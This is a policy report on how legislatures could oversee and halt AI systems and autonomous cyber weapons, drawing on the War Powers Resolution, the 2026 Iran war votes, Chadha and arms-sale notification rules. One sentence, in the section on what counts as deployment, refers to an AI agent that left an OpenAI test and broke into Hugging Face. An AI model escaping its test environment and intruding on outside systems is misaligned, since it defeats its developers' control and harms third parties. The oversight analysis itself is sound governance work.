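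None of these provisions is law. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's defence bill on 14 July, partly over the war with Iran. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. According to Defense Daily, Tim Kaine, a senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, which would tie the AI provisions to a much larger argument about money.

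### A 72-hour notice for autonomous cyber weapons

Malik and colleagues start from the claim that no domestic legislature has ever reviewed a decision to authorise an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted. Their three examples are Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment and that they attribute to the United States and Israel; NotPetya, Russian malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure.

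These cases are weak evidence about AI, and only Stuxnet could have been a matter for Congress. Stuxnet and NotPetya spread by following instructions that people had written in advance. The paper calls Volt Typhoon the most AI-intensive of the three, but the technique it cites, "living off the land", means using tools already on the victim's network, which human hackers do too.

The proposed duty applies when the government deploys a system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, and the system can start cyber operations without a person approving each one as it happens. Purely defensive tools are exempt, to avoid discouraging their use.

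Before the duty applies, the government must also have established internally who is responsible for the deployment. The paper divides this into "operational attribution", a record of which unit or commander configured and activated the system, and "command attribution". Command attribution requires that the authorising commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use. This requirement is odd for a routine notice because it is close to the test for a commander's criminal liability. Elsewhere the paper describes the trigger more simply, as the government's own determination when it authorises the system.

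The government would have 72 hours from authorisation to notify a legislative committee with a legal right to classified material. The notice would confirm that the attribution work and a proportionality assessment had been done, and would identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects, but would omit the underlying evidence. The committee would later publish a redacted summary.

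In the June example, the committee would hear by 4 June, four days before the agent started. But if the agent started on the day of authorisation, it could act for three days before anyone in the legislature knew. The proposal therefore doesn't guarantee advance review, even though the paper criticises its absence. Existing US law is stricter on timing for covert action, which the President must normally report before it begins. The proposal would improve reporting of military cyber operations, where Malik and colleagues suggest amending section 484 so that the Pentagon reports each deployment.

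A government could meet the deadline with a vague or false document. To discourage this, the committee would have the power to question, in a closed session, the technical staff who reviewed the deployment. Members could ask whether a reviewer had read the authorisation record, which factors went into the proportionality assessment and who approved it. The reasoning is that one false memo is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to keep a false story consistent through repeated questioning. If the government failed to give notice, a separate reporting duty would apply.

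Malik and colleagues acknowledge a problem with having the committee question reviewers. Political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators prefer "fire alarms", where they wait for someone to complain, over "police patrols", where they go looking for trouble, because patrols take more of their time and effort. Questioning reviewers is a patrol, but Malik and colleagues suggest that a dated notice would make it less work because the committee would know where to look. They present this as an inference and know of no direct test of it in classified oversight.

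The administration might also keep its reviewers from testifying, given the White House counsel's November instruction to agencies about appearing before Congress. Congress then couldn't check whether the reviewers' accounts match.

### Who could lawfully receive the notice

The paper scores oversight committees in six democracies on whether they have a statutory right to classified material, can compel evidence, meet in closed session, can publish findings and have a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six met the requirements for access and closed sessions, but Malik and colleagues stopped seeing this as good news when they looked at what the same laws exclude.

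| Committee | Right to classified material | Main obstacle to the 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | It and the Prime Minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| US intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action; military operations fall under other rules |
| India's Standing Committee on Defence | No | It depends on what the government volunteers |
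| Germany's parliamentary oversight panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | It oversees three intelligence services, not the military's cyber forces |
| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | The law withholds ongoing operations and the instructions for them |
| Australia's intelligence and security committee | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

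A notice within 72 hours of authorisation would nearly always concern a current or planned operation, and several of these laws keep such operations from the committees. The paper suggests that they do so because legislators could see secrets only if they promised not to second-guess operations in progress. It concludes that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for covert action.

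The British entry is somewhat too strict, since the Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider operational matters that the Prime Minister refers to it or that agencies volunteer. The American entry is also too narrow, because sections 395 and 396 already require reports to the defence committees on particular military cyber operations. Congress would have to create the earlier deadline, but it would not first have to lift a general ban on reporting operational detail.

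Malik and colleagues did the scoring themselves, then checked it with three separate instances of a large language model that had not seen their paper. Each instance scored the six committees on the same five points and on a sixth question, whether the committee may lawfully receive material about a particular ongoing or proposed operation. The instances agreed on 30 of the 36 scores, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) On the sixth question, all three answered "yes" for the United States, "partial" for Germany and "no" for the rest.

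The check supports the paper's scores less strongly than the kappa suggests. It shows that the model is consistent with itself, but copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes. Agreement on whether a committee can compel evidence was poor, at 0.24. The instances matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53% of cells, though 94% were within one step, and the researchers generally scored more generously. The instances also worked from the legal texts named for them, so they were unlikely to notice that the American list was missing two statutes. The paper says that the check does not replace a second human coder.

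### Closing the loophole

The most serious objection to the scheme is that the duty to notify begins only when the government finds internally that command responsibility is established, so a government that never makes that finding never owes a notice. Malik and colleagues accept this and say the law should attach the duty to the authorisation of the deployment, since somebody has to approve it whatever paperwork follows.

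They model their proposal on a Canadian law, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act. As they describe it, the committee may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the responsible minister determines that a review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons, and the review can go ahead once the activity ends. In their version, the committee would always receive the authorisation record within 72 hours, and the minister could postpone only the review. Canada's law does not require this notice, so the most important part of the proposal would be new in Canada too.

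Attaching the duty to authorisation is an improvement, but officials could still evade it. A President could sign one broad approval for a whole class of agents, file one notice and let commanders decide on each deployment. Officials could describe an agent as defensive, or have a person click "approve" for each attack without examining it. The American covert-action law deals with part of this by requiring a new report for a significant change or undertaking, and a similar clause could cover a new target or a wider role for the agent. The Canadian approach also depends on operations ending, so a minister could indefinitely postpone the review of an agent that never leaves a foreign network.

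Even if every notice arrived on time, the committee could not halt anything. Malik and colleagues describe democratic accountability as a "non-legal" layer meant to provide legitimacy. It produces a published finding. A committee that learned on 4 June about an agent due to start on 8 June could question the reviewers and urge the President to reconsider, but if he refused, the agent would start on schedule.

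## How the War Powers Resolution works and what it has stopped

The laws on covert action and cyberattacks require the executive branch to notify Congress of an operation but give Congress no way to end it. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress and also sets a deadline for withdrawing forces. Congress passed it in 1973 in response to the Vietnam War, overriding Richard Nixon's veto by 284 votes to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate.

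### The statute part by part

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), Section 2 of the law states that the President may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a law specifically authorizing it, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. Section 3 requires him to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending them, and to keep consulting while they remain. In practice, the President decides when consultation is possible, so he can easily skip it.

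Section 4 requires a report to the leaders of both houses within 48 hours. It covers three kinds of deployment:

- forces enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent (section 4(a)(1));
- forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, except for supply, repair or training (section 4(a)(2));
- reinforcements substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force that is already in a foreign country (section 4(a)(3)).

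Each report must give the circumstances that made the deployment necessary, the legal authority for it, and its expected scope and duration. The President must report again at least every six months while the deployment lasts.

Only the first kind of deployment starts the 60-day clock. Under section 5(b), the President must end the use of force 60 days after he submits a section 4(a)(1) report or should have submitted one. The limit does not apply if Congress declares war, authorises the operation, extends the period by law or cannot meet because of an armed attack. The President can take another 30 days if he certifies that he needs them to withdraw the troops safely. An unauthorised operation can therefore last at most 92 days: two before the report, 60 after it and 30 for the withdrawal.

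Section 5(c) lets Congress order the forces out sooner by concurrent resolution. After the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision cast doubt on that power in 1983, Congress added a fast-track procedure for ordering a withdrawal by joint resolution.

The fast-track rules stop committees and party leaders from delaying a measure indefinitely. A concurrent resolution to withdraw forces must leave committee within 15 days and get a vote within three more, and the second house then has the same deadlines. This can take up to 36 days, plus a few more if the two houses pass different texts. A bill to authorise an operation has a separate timetable, counted backwards from the end of the 60 days. The 1983 procedure for joint resolutions speeds up action only in the Senate.

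Section 8(a) forbids anyone to infer permission to fight from another law or a treaty unless that law or treaty specifically authorises hostilities and refers to the War Powers Resolution.

### Who controls the clock

Under the resolution's text, the President cannot keep the 60-day clock from starting by failing to report, because it can also start on the date a report was due. But he can submit a report without saying which of the three reporting clauses it falls under. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, past administrations have sometimes argued afterwards that the 60 days never began because they had reported under one of the two clauses that don't start the clock.

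The War Powers Resolution Reporting Project, a public database, listed 137 of these 48-hour reports as of November 2026. Only one is generally counted as having cited section 4(a)(1). Gerald Ford filed it in 1975 after US forces had recovered the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. The operation was already over, so the 60-day limit had no effect.

Presidents have also reported parts of a longer conflict separately. If each strike counts as a new episode, each has its own 60 days. *The War Clock Never Stopped*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites an analysis by Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane that found Ronald Reagan, Barack Obama and Joe Biden all tried to avoid the limit in this way.

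If a President does this, Congress can pass a law setting the date the clock started, but he can veto it. Members of Congress have sued several times without getting a court to enforce the limit.

### Lebanon, Kosovo, Libya and Yemen

Congress set the start date once. Reagan had sent Marines to Lebanon as part of a multinational force, and by the autumn of 1983 they were under fire. Congress passed a law declaring that section 4(a)(1) had applied since 29 August and allowing the Marines to stay for 18 months. That October, a truck bomb killed 241 American service members. Reagan withdrew the Marines early in 1984, about a year before their permission ran out. The Resolution had led him to bargain with Congress, but the bombing did much more to end the mission.

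In 1999 Bill Clinton kept bombing Serbian forces over Kosovo for more than two weeks past the 60-day limit. His lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly authorised the campaign by paying for it, which is the kind of inference section 8(a) forbids.

The bombing of Libya continued past the campaign's 60th day, 20 May 2011. Obama's lawyers relied on the word "hostilities", which the statute does not define. The State Department argued that American involvement was too limited to count as hostilities, although lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department disagreed. NATO was in command by then, but American aircraft were still flying about a quarter of the missions. The House rebuked Obama by 268 votes to 145, and the campaign went on until October. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* reports that the Clinton administration made a similar argument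 in 1993, when it said it needed no approval for strikes in Somalia because the hostilities there were not "sustained".

The House committee that wrote the 1973 law understood "hostilities" much more broadly. Its report, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, included confrontations "in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Months of airstrikes very likely fit that definition. But a committee report isn't part of the statute, and no court has made a President follow it.

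In 2019 both houses passed a joint resolution to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, by 54 to 46 in the Senate and 247 to 175 in the House. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override the veto. In 2020 he vetoed a resolution on Iran that both houses had passed, with 55 votes in the Senate. The Senate's attempt to override that veto got 49 votes.

### Iran in 2026

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, describing his report as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution. Lawfare points out that the report did not mention section 4(a)(1), and quotes the legal basis he gave for the strikes, his "constitutional authority as Commander in Chief and Chief Executive". Sixty days from the report was 1 May, which Just Security's *At the 60-Day Mark, the Iran War is Triply Illegal* uses as the deadline.

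The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 7 April. On 30 April Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that the administration understood a ceasefire to pause or stop the clock. The next day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated". In the same letter he described the threat from Iran as still "significant", according to Reason's *Trump Had 60 Days To End the Iran War* (2026). Trump also told reporters that day that the Resolution was "totally unconstitutional".

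The letter said that hostilities had begun on 28 February, and Lawfare reads this as conceding that the clock had started. The administration was left arguing that the clock had since stopped.

JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) argues that a ceasefire does not stop the clock, because the forces still face imminent hostilities. Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* accepts that a genuine ceasefire could be seen as ending one military operation, so that a new clock would start if the ceasefire failed. It adds that a peace agreement followed by withdrawals would have ended the hostilities on almost any definition. Trump had neither on 1 May, and the blockade of Iranian ports he had announced in April makes it harder to believe that the confrontation was over.

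Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the end of the operation on 5 May. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026) puts this at 60 days after the fighting began, but it was 66, and the legal deadline had passed four days earlier.

The ceasefire broke down, and Trump notified Congress in July that military action had restarted on 7 July. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) describes his letter as opening a new 60-day window. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* infers that the administration was treating the July strikes as separate hostilities with their own 60-day clock. POGO finds that separation implausible because the administration had not treated months of relative calm between June 2025 and February 2026 as the end of the earlier fighting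 with Iran.

The second window closed in September. According to Newsbeast's *60 ημέρες χαμένες και μία συμφωνία νεκρή*, a Greek report that draws on the New York Times, by mid-August nobody had publicly reported an American strike since late July, but the blockade was back in force. In November US forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island. Weiss (2026) reports in *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes* that Washington called those strikes defensive.

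### Twenty-one votes

Congress voted on the war 21 times between March and 19 November, six times in the House and 15 in the Senate. The count is the New York Times', relayed by Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). These were the main ones:

| Date | House of Congress | For | Against | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47 | 53 | Joint resolution |
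| 5 March | House | 212 | 219 | Concurrent resolution |
| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 | Concurrent resolution |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 | The House's June resolution |
| 24 June | Senate | 47 | 50 | Joint resolution |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | A second concurrent resolution |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 | The Senate's own measure |
| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 | A third concurrent resolution |
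| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | The House's July resolution |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | The House's September resolution |

The June resolution was the first since 1973 in which both houses directed a President to remove forces from hostilities, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). But it was only a concurrent resolution, and Trump didn't comply. In July, the White House said in a policy statement that such resolutions lack the force of law (KIRO 7, *House again passes a resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*). Some Democrats argue that they still bind the President on matters of war because no court has ruled on that point (Kim, Main and Rimmer, 2026, *House rebukes Trump in vote to restrict his Iran war powers*).

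The day after the June vote, Trump had an angry lunch with Republican senators. Several then changed their votes, and the joint resolution failed. Even if it had passed, Trump could have vetoed it, as he did with others in 2019 and 2020.

Republicans lost the midterm elections, partly because of the war, but the Senate still blocked another war powers measure in November. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the September measure, voted against this one. "This one doesn't go to the president, so it's just a statement from Congress," he told CBS News in *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Josh Hawley, another Republican, argued that the current operation did not legally amount to hostilities. Both were more open to using Congress's control of funding, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations*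 (2026).

Democrats want the government funding bill due by 11 December to include a ban on spending for offensive operations in Iran. The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion as of 13 November. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont warned that even with a ban, some money might still reach the war, because the President has some power to move funds within the Pentagon.

### Has the law failed?

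The War Powers Resolution has arguably failed. In 53 years no President has clearly ended an operation because the 60 days ran out. The operations in Kosovo, Libya and Iran all went past the deadline, and the administration made a different legal argument each time. The Resolution may even have made short wars easier to start, because some people read section 5(b) as letting the President fight for any reason for 60 days, although under section 8(d) the law gives him no new authority to use force.

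The main argument for the law is that it produces disclosure. Presidents dispute the Resolution's limits, yet they have filed well over a hundred reports under it. A report fixes a start date and commits the President to a legal theory in writing, so his critics could cite the 1 May letter against him. The fast-track rules also put members of Congress on the record 21 times in nine months about a war that many of them would have preferred not to vote on.

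Other laws require disclosure that the War Powers Resolution does not. In June, government watchdogs began a legally required review of the Iran war, even as officials insisted that the hostilities were over (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*).

There is good evidence that the Resolution gets Presidents to disclose military operations, but only thin evidence that its deadline keeps them short. The Iran ceasefire came 24 days before the limit, but the war was also unpopular and had pushed up oil prices. The deadline did affect how officials talked. Trump sent his letter on the day of the deadline, and the Los Angeles Times describes officials avoiding the word "war" in favour of terms such as "conflict" and "excursion". Some Presidents may also have planned shorter operations, or dropped plans for long ones, to avoid a fight with Congress, but there is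 no public record of such decisions.

### The same rules for AI

Congress wrote the Resolution for troops, so this report applies it to AI by analogy. The table lists each main part of the Resolution with its nearest equivalent for a model that a federal agency runs and for one that a company runs.

| Part of the Resolution | Federal agency's model | Company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The agency briefs its committees before using the model | The company gives officials early access |
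| 48-hour report | The agency reports to Congress | The company reports to an agency, which must pass the report on |
| 60-day limit | The agency stops using the model unless Congress approves | The company withdraws the model unless Congress approves |
| 30-day extension | Time to move essential work to another system | Time for customers to switch |
| Withdrawal by concurrent resolution | Doubtful since *Chadha* | No legal force against the company |
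| Fast-track votes | The same | The same |

The fast-track rules would be the easiest part to copy. They govern Congress's own procedure, so they could apply no matter who deployed the model. A minority that cannot get a bill past the committee chairs could still force the full chamber to vote on whether a particular model should stay in use. The rules could also protect the measure from a Senate filibuster, but the President could still veto it.

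A version of section 8(a) would help with government agencies' use of AI models. Congress pays for government software through large spending bills, and an administration could argue, as Clinton's did over Kosovo, that paying for a model meant approving its use. The law could state that only a measure naming the model or the programme counts as approval.

The 60-day limit might work better against a company than it has against Presidents. If a company kept a model running past a deadline set by statute, the government could ask a court to order it to stop and to impose fines. The company could challenge the law, but if it declared the law unconstitutional and carried on, as Trump did in May, it would risk those penalties. If an agency ran the model, the government would have to enforce the limit against itself.

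### What would count as deployment

"Deployment" could turn out to be as open to interpretation as "hostilities". An agency could in good faith call its use of a model a pilot, and a company could in good faith call a release a research preview. If the deployer's choice of label determines whether the clock runs, the law has the same weakness that lets Presidents leave section 4(a)(1) out of their reports.

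A better trigger would be a fact that someone else can check. For a company, it could be the first day anyone outside the development team can use the model, which covers limited releases and most internal use. For an agency, it could be the first day the model works with real data or sends instructions to a live system. Neither trigger would have covered the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it came out of a test inside OpenAI. Adding "or contacts any outside computer system" would have covered it, but only from the moment it got out.

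A duty to report on frontier AI could have three levels, modeled on the three clauses of section 4. A company or agency could have to file a basic report when it puts a frontier model into use, as the President does when combat-equipped troops enter a country. It could have to file another when it greatly expands the model's role, for example by letting it act without a person's approval, as the President does when sending large reinforcements. A report of actual or imminent serious harm would correspond to section 4(a)(1).

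Under the 1973 law, only that last category starts the clock, so the President has a reason to file reports under one of the others. An AI law could avoid this by starting the clock with every report, or by having someone other than the deployer, such as an inspector general, choose the category. The first option is simpler but would put many harmless deployments before Congress.

### Whether a new version restarts the clock

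The July notice on Iran shows how much the deadline depends on what counts as a new operation. The problem is worse with software because developers change it all the time. Suppose an agency starts using an AI agent on 1 March under a law that allows 60 days without approval. Its deadline is 30 April. If it installs a new version on 20 April and the clock restarts, the deadline moves to 19 June. Another update on 9 June moves it to 8 August, and an agency that kept updating its agent every 50 days would never need approval.

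A rule that updates never count would also have a problem, because Congress might approve a fairly modest system in April and find a far more capable one running under the same approval in September.

The law could tie the 60-day clock to the programme, so that it keeps running through every update, change of name and brief suspension. A large gain in capability or autonomy would require a new report and end any earlier approval, but would not restart the clock. Somebody would still have to decide which gains are large. State laws already leave much of that judgement to the developer, and for a classified military agent it would probably fall to an official in the department that wants to use the agent.

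The law needs a rule for suspensions, because otherwise a company could take a model offline on day 59 and relaunch it a week later, claiming that the first deployment had ended. The law could count all the days a model is in use over a year, or require a long minimum gap before a new period begins. The War Powers Resolution has neither rule, which is why commentators could disagree in good faith about whether the April ceasefire had ended hostilities.

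### Sixty days and software

A sixty-day limit makes sense for troops because the fast-track timetable for authorising an operation uses up most of that time, and bringing soldiers home safely is slow. Software can do damage much faster. NotPetya, the Russian malware, spread around the world within hours in 2017. Even the 48-hour report could reach Congress after an attack like that had finished.

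Shortening the period to two or three days would not help much, because neither house could hold a hearing and pass a bill in that time. An emergency stop has to come from someone who can act within hours, which realistically means an official or the company itself. Congress could still decide within weeks whether a model should stay in use.

The Resolution's default would be another problem if applied to AI. A military operation must end if Congress does nothing, which is reasonable for wars because they are rare and the Constitution says Congress should decide on them. But if five AI companies each released three covered models a year, Congress would have to pass 15 laws a year to keep them available. A funding dispute or a blocked vote could take a harmless model away from millions of people, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for blanket approval in advance.

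For companies, it would make more sense to apply the 60-day limit to the halt order. An official could stop a dangerous model at once, and the order would lapse after 60 days unless Congress extended it. This would protect companies from indefinite halts without a vote, and Congress would have to consider only the few models that had worried an official enough to stop them. The original default fits an agency's autonomous weapon or hacking agent better, because there are fewer of those, no paying customers depend on them, and Congress already decides whether to fund them.

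## Ways a legislature could order a halt itself

For about fifty years, Congress included legislative vetoes in many laws. These clauses let one or both houses cancel an executive action without presenting the decision to the President, who could have vetoed it. The Supreme Court struck them down in 1983, but Congress has several lawful substitutes, which differ mostly in what happens if nobody acts.

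### The Chadha decision

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to Ohio from Kenya as a student, and his visa expired in 1972. In 1974 the Immigration and Naturalization Service suspended his deportation because of the hardship it would cause. The law required the agency to report each suspension to Congress and let either house reverse it. In December 1975 a House committee picked six people, including Chadha, from a list of 340 and proposed to refuse them residence. The House agreed without debate or a recorded vote, before members had received the text of the proposal.

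Chadha won by seven votes to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha*. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the seven justices in the majority, considered the House's vote lawmaking because it changed the rights and duties of people outside Congress. Chadha had to leave, and the Attorney General had to deport him. Lawmaking requires both houses to pass the same text and present it to the President. The Constitution makes a few exceptions, such as impeachment and the Senate's votes on appointments and treaties. James Madison had worried that Congress would dodge the President's veto by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", so the framers added a clause to cover those.

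An order to halt an AI model would also change what people outside Congress may do, whether they work for a company or an agency, so neither a concurrent resolution nor a committee could impose one.

Lewis Powell, the seventh justice, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought the House had acted like a court by judging six named people, who had no hearing or lawyer. A company could make a similar complaint if Congress singled out its model, and also invoke the constitutional rule against laws that punish a named party.

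The ruling removed the House's veto but left the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations in place. If an AI law let an official approve deployments subject to a one-house veto, a court could likewise strike down the veto and leave the official able to approve deployments without that check. Congress could guard against this with a clause ending the official's approval power if the veto were struck down.

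### White's dissent and the case for overruling

Justice Byron White thought the majority was wrong to strike down the legislative veto, because it let Congress delegate decisions to agencies, as modern government requires, without losing control of them. He also argued that the House had not made law. Chadha was deportable unless the government made an exception, so White treated the suspension of his deportation as a proposal and the veto as one house's refusal to approve it. Burger replied that this theory would amount to amending the Constitution.

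White's argument would fit a licensing system in which no model could run without permission and either house could refuse it. The argument is much weaker when applied to an order to withdraw a model that was legal until Congress voted.

Just Security's *The Court Gutted Congress’s War Power. It’s Time to Give It Back*, an essay from the first weeks of the Iran war, asks the Court to overrule *Chadha* or at least limit it. Its author, who worked for the Senate's negotiators on the War Powers Resolution in 1973, makes three main arguments:

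- In later cases, such as *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Court gave great weight to long-settled practice between the branches, and Congress had used legislative vetoes for decades.
- The War Powers Resolution itself went to the President, and Congress overrode his veto, so a concurrent resolution under it rests on a valid law.
- The Resolution gives the President no new power, so a vote to withdraw troops does not take back something Congress delegated. Congress is using its own share of the war power.

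Presidents' objections to legislative vetoes weaken the argument from practice. Jimmy Carter sent Congress a message in 1978 attacking such vetoes in general. The second argument would also have saved the veto used against Chadha, since the immigration law that authorized it was properly enacted too. Burger answered this argument in a footnote, writing that a President's assent to a bill does not protect it from judicial review.

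The third argument is the strongest, and Powell left some room for it by saying the validity of a veto might depend on its context. But it would do little to help Congress halt AI systems, because Congress regulates companies by passing laws under its commerce power, and agencies mostly run software under authority that Congress gave them. If the Court limited *Chadha* to delegated powers, a concurrent resolution might be able to stop an AI weapon in an unauthorised war, but it still could not stop a chatbot.

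### An official who answers to Congress

*Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision, bars Congress from giving the halt power to an official it controls. That rules out the obvious candidate, the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

The case concerned a 1985 deficit-reduction law under which the Comptroller General decided how much to cut from each programme and the President had to order those cuts. Presidents appoint the Comptroller General, but Congress can remove him by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The Court held that deciding the cuts was executing the law, and that Congress may not keep the power to remove an official who does this, except by impeachment. An official whom Congress can remove has a reason to do what it wants, so control over him would give Congress much the same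 power that *Chadha* had denied it.

White dissented again. He pointed out that the President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress could hardly fire the Comptroller General on its own. He seems right that Congress had little control, but the majority was concerned that the removal power existed at all, however hard it was to use.

The Government Accountability Office could still inspect an agency's model and tell Congress that it was dangerous, but could not order the agency to switch it off. A panel of legislators could not give that order either. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. Lau and colleagues report that House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. The caucus can investigate and propose bills, but any binding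 order has to come from a law or from an official outside Congress.

### What the Court left open

*Chadha* left Congress with options besides ordinary bills. In another footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted time limits on an agency's authority and formal reporting requirements. It also compared the immigration law, without its veto, to a "report and wait" procedure it had approved in 1941.

Congress can choose among four lawful designs. It can let a deployment begin and reserve a fast-track period for passing a joint resolution of disapproval. It can require the deployer to give notice and wait before starting. It can grant permission that lapses unless Congress renews it. Finally, it can cut off funding.

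Joint resolutions of disapproval work best when the President wants to undo somebody else's decision. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can use one to cancel an agency's regulation. It did so only once before 2017, then fifteen times that year, after Trump replaced Barack Obama. An AI law on this model could help a new President and Congress reverse an earlier administration's approvals, but it would be much less useful against an approval that the current President supported.

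A permission that lapses has the opposite problem, because Congress must vote to let anything continue. In 1948 Congress required both houses to approve every suspended deportation under the immigration law. The next year the House Judiciary Committee called the system unworkable because of the thousands of cases a year. A lapse rule covering every commercial AI model could become unworkable for the same reason.

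### Fifty years of arms sales

Arms sales offer the best evidence on these designs, because Congress has used two versions of the same disapproval procedure since 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the first version required the President to notify Congress of large sales and let Congress block them by concurrent resolution within 20 days. Congress extended the period to 30 days in 1976. In 1986, after *Chadha*, it replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

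The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) describes the current rules. The President must notify Congress 30 days before completing a sale of major defence equipment worth at least $14 million, or of other defence articles or services worth at least $50 million. For NATO members and five other close partners, the period is 15 days and the thresholds are higher. The rules also cover exports by private manufacturers, who need a government licence, and Congress gets notice before the State Department issues it.

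Congress has never blocked a proposed arms sale through a joint resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when Ronald Reagan proposed selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62, both well over two-thirds. Reagan vetoed the measure but dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. Only 66 senators then voted to override, one short, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

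In May 2019 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, declared an emergency to skip the usual wait for 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22. The House passed three of them, and Trump vetoed all three on 24 July. The Senate failed to override him on 29 July, 66 days after the emergency declaration. Even if the override had succeeded, Congress would have missed a 60-day deadline.

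The President's veto explains only part of this record. The Congressional Research Service counted 172 concurrent resolutions against arms sales, and only one, against Reagan's 1981 sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, reached a vote in both houses. The House voted 301 to 111 against the sale, but the Senate let it through by 52 to 48 after Reagan made written commitments about it. Congress had the legislative veto in 1981 and still did not stop the sale. If an AI law somehow restored the legislative veto, Congress might rarely use it.

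In April 2026, the Senate blocked attempts to stop sales to Israel of bulldozers, by 59 to 40, and bombs, by 63 to 36. Newsmax's *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026) reports that supporters of the attempts hoped at least to pressure the U.S. and Israeli governments to protect civilians.

Notifying Congress of arms sales has had more effect than one would guess from the formal votes. Before the official 30-day review period begins, the State Department informally notifies the foreign affairs committees. If a member objects, the department generally holds the sale while they negotiate, although the law does not require it to. The Congressional Research Service concludes that opposition in Congress has changed the timing and contents of some sales and may have deterred others. An agency planning to use a new AI model might accept a similar hold because it has to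 return to the same committees for money every year, but a company would have less reason to accept one.

The arms law also covers upgrades. If the government improves a weapon's technology after telling Congress about the sale, it must report the change at least 45 days before delivery. Large enough upgrades require a new notice and a new review. An AI law could apply the same rule to major model updates.

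Two things weaken the waiting period: it keeps running during a congressional recess, and the President can skip it by declaring an emergency. Joe Biden's administration did this for Ukraine and Israel, and Trump's did it early in the Iran war. Any AI law would need an exception for emergencies, such as using a model to repel a cyberattack. Congress could make the exception expire after a week or two, so that an emergency would delay the review but not eliminate it.

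Balkinization's *A Different Approach to War Powers* (2026) considers what to do if a crisis comes while Congress is away. It suggests fast-track rules like those for cancelling regulations, but with limits much shorter than the 20 days those rules give committees and the ten hours they give the Senate floor. Some states let a special committee act for the whole legislature, but *Chadha* prevents Congress from doing that. Members could meet online, though a serious cyberattack might take down the network they needed.

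Responsible Statecraft's *The Chadha effect* (2021) describes a bill by Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders as a workaround for the *Chadha* ruling. The bill would have required Congress to vote to approve major sales of the most dangerous weapons, so inaction would have blocked a sale instead of allowing it. It did not pass.

### Cutting off the money

If an agency needs new money for a model, either house can block the model by refusing to pass the appropriation, and the President has nothing to veto. But agencies usually pay for software from large accounts that cover many other things, so refusing to fund an account to stop one model could shut down a department.

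Congress would more likely add a rider to a spending bill, barring spending on that model. A rider is part of a law, so it needs the President's signature or a veto override. The President is more likely to accept a rider than a separate bill, because vetoing it would also mean losing the rest of the bill's funding.

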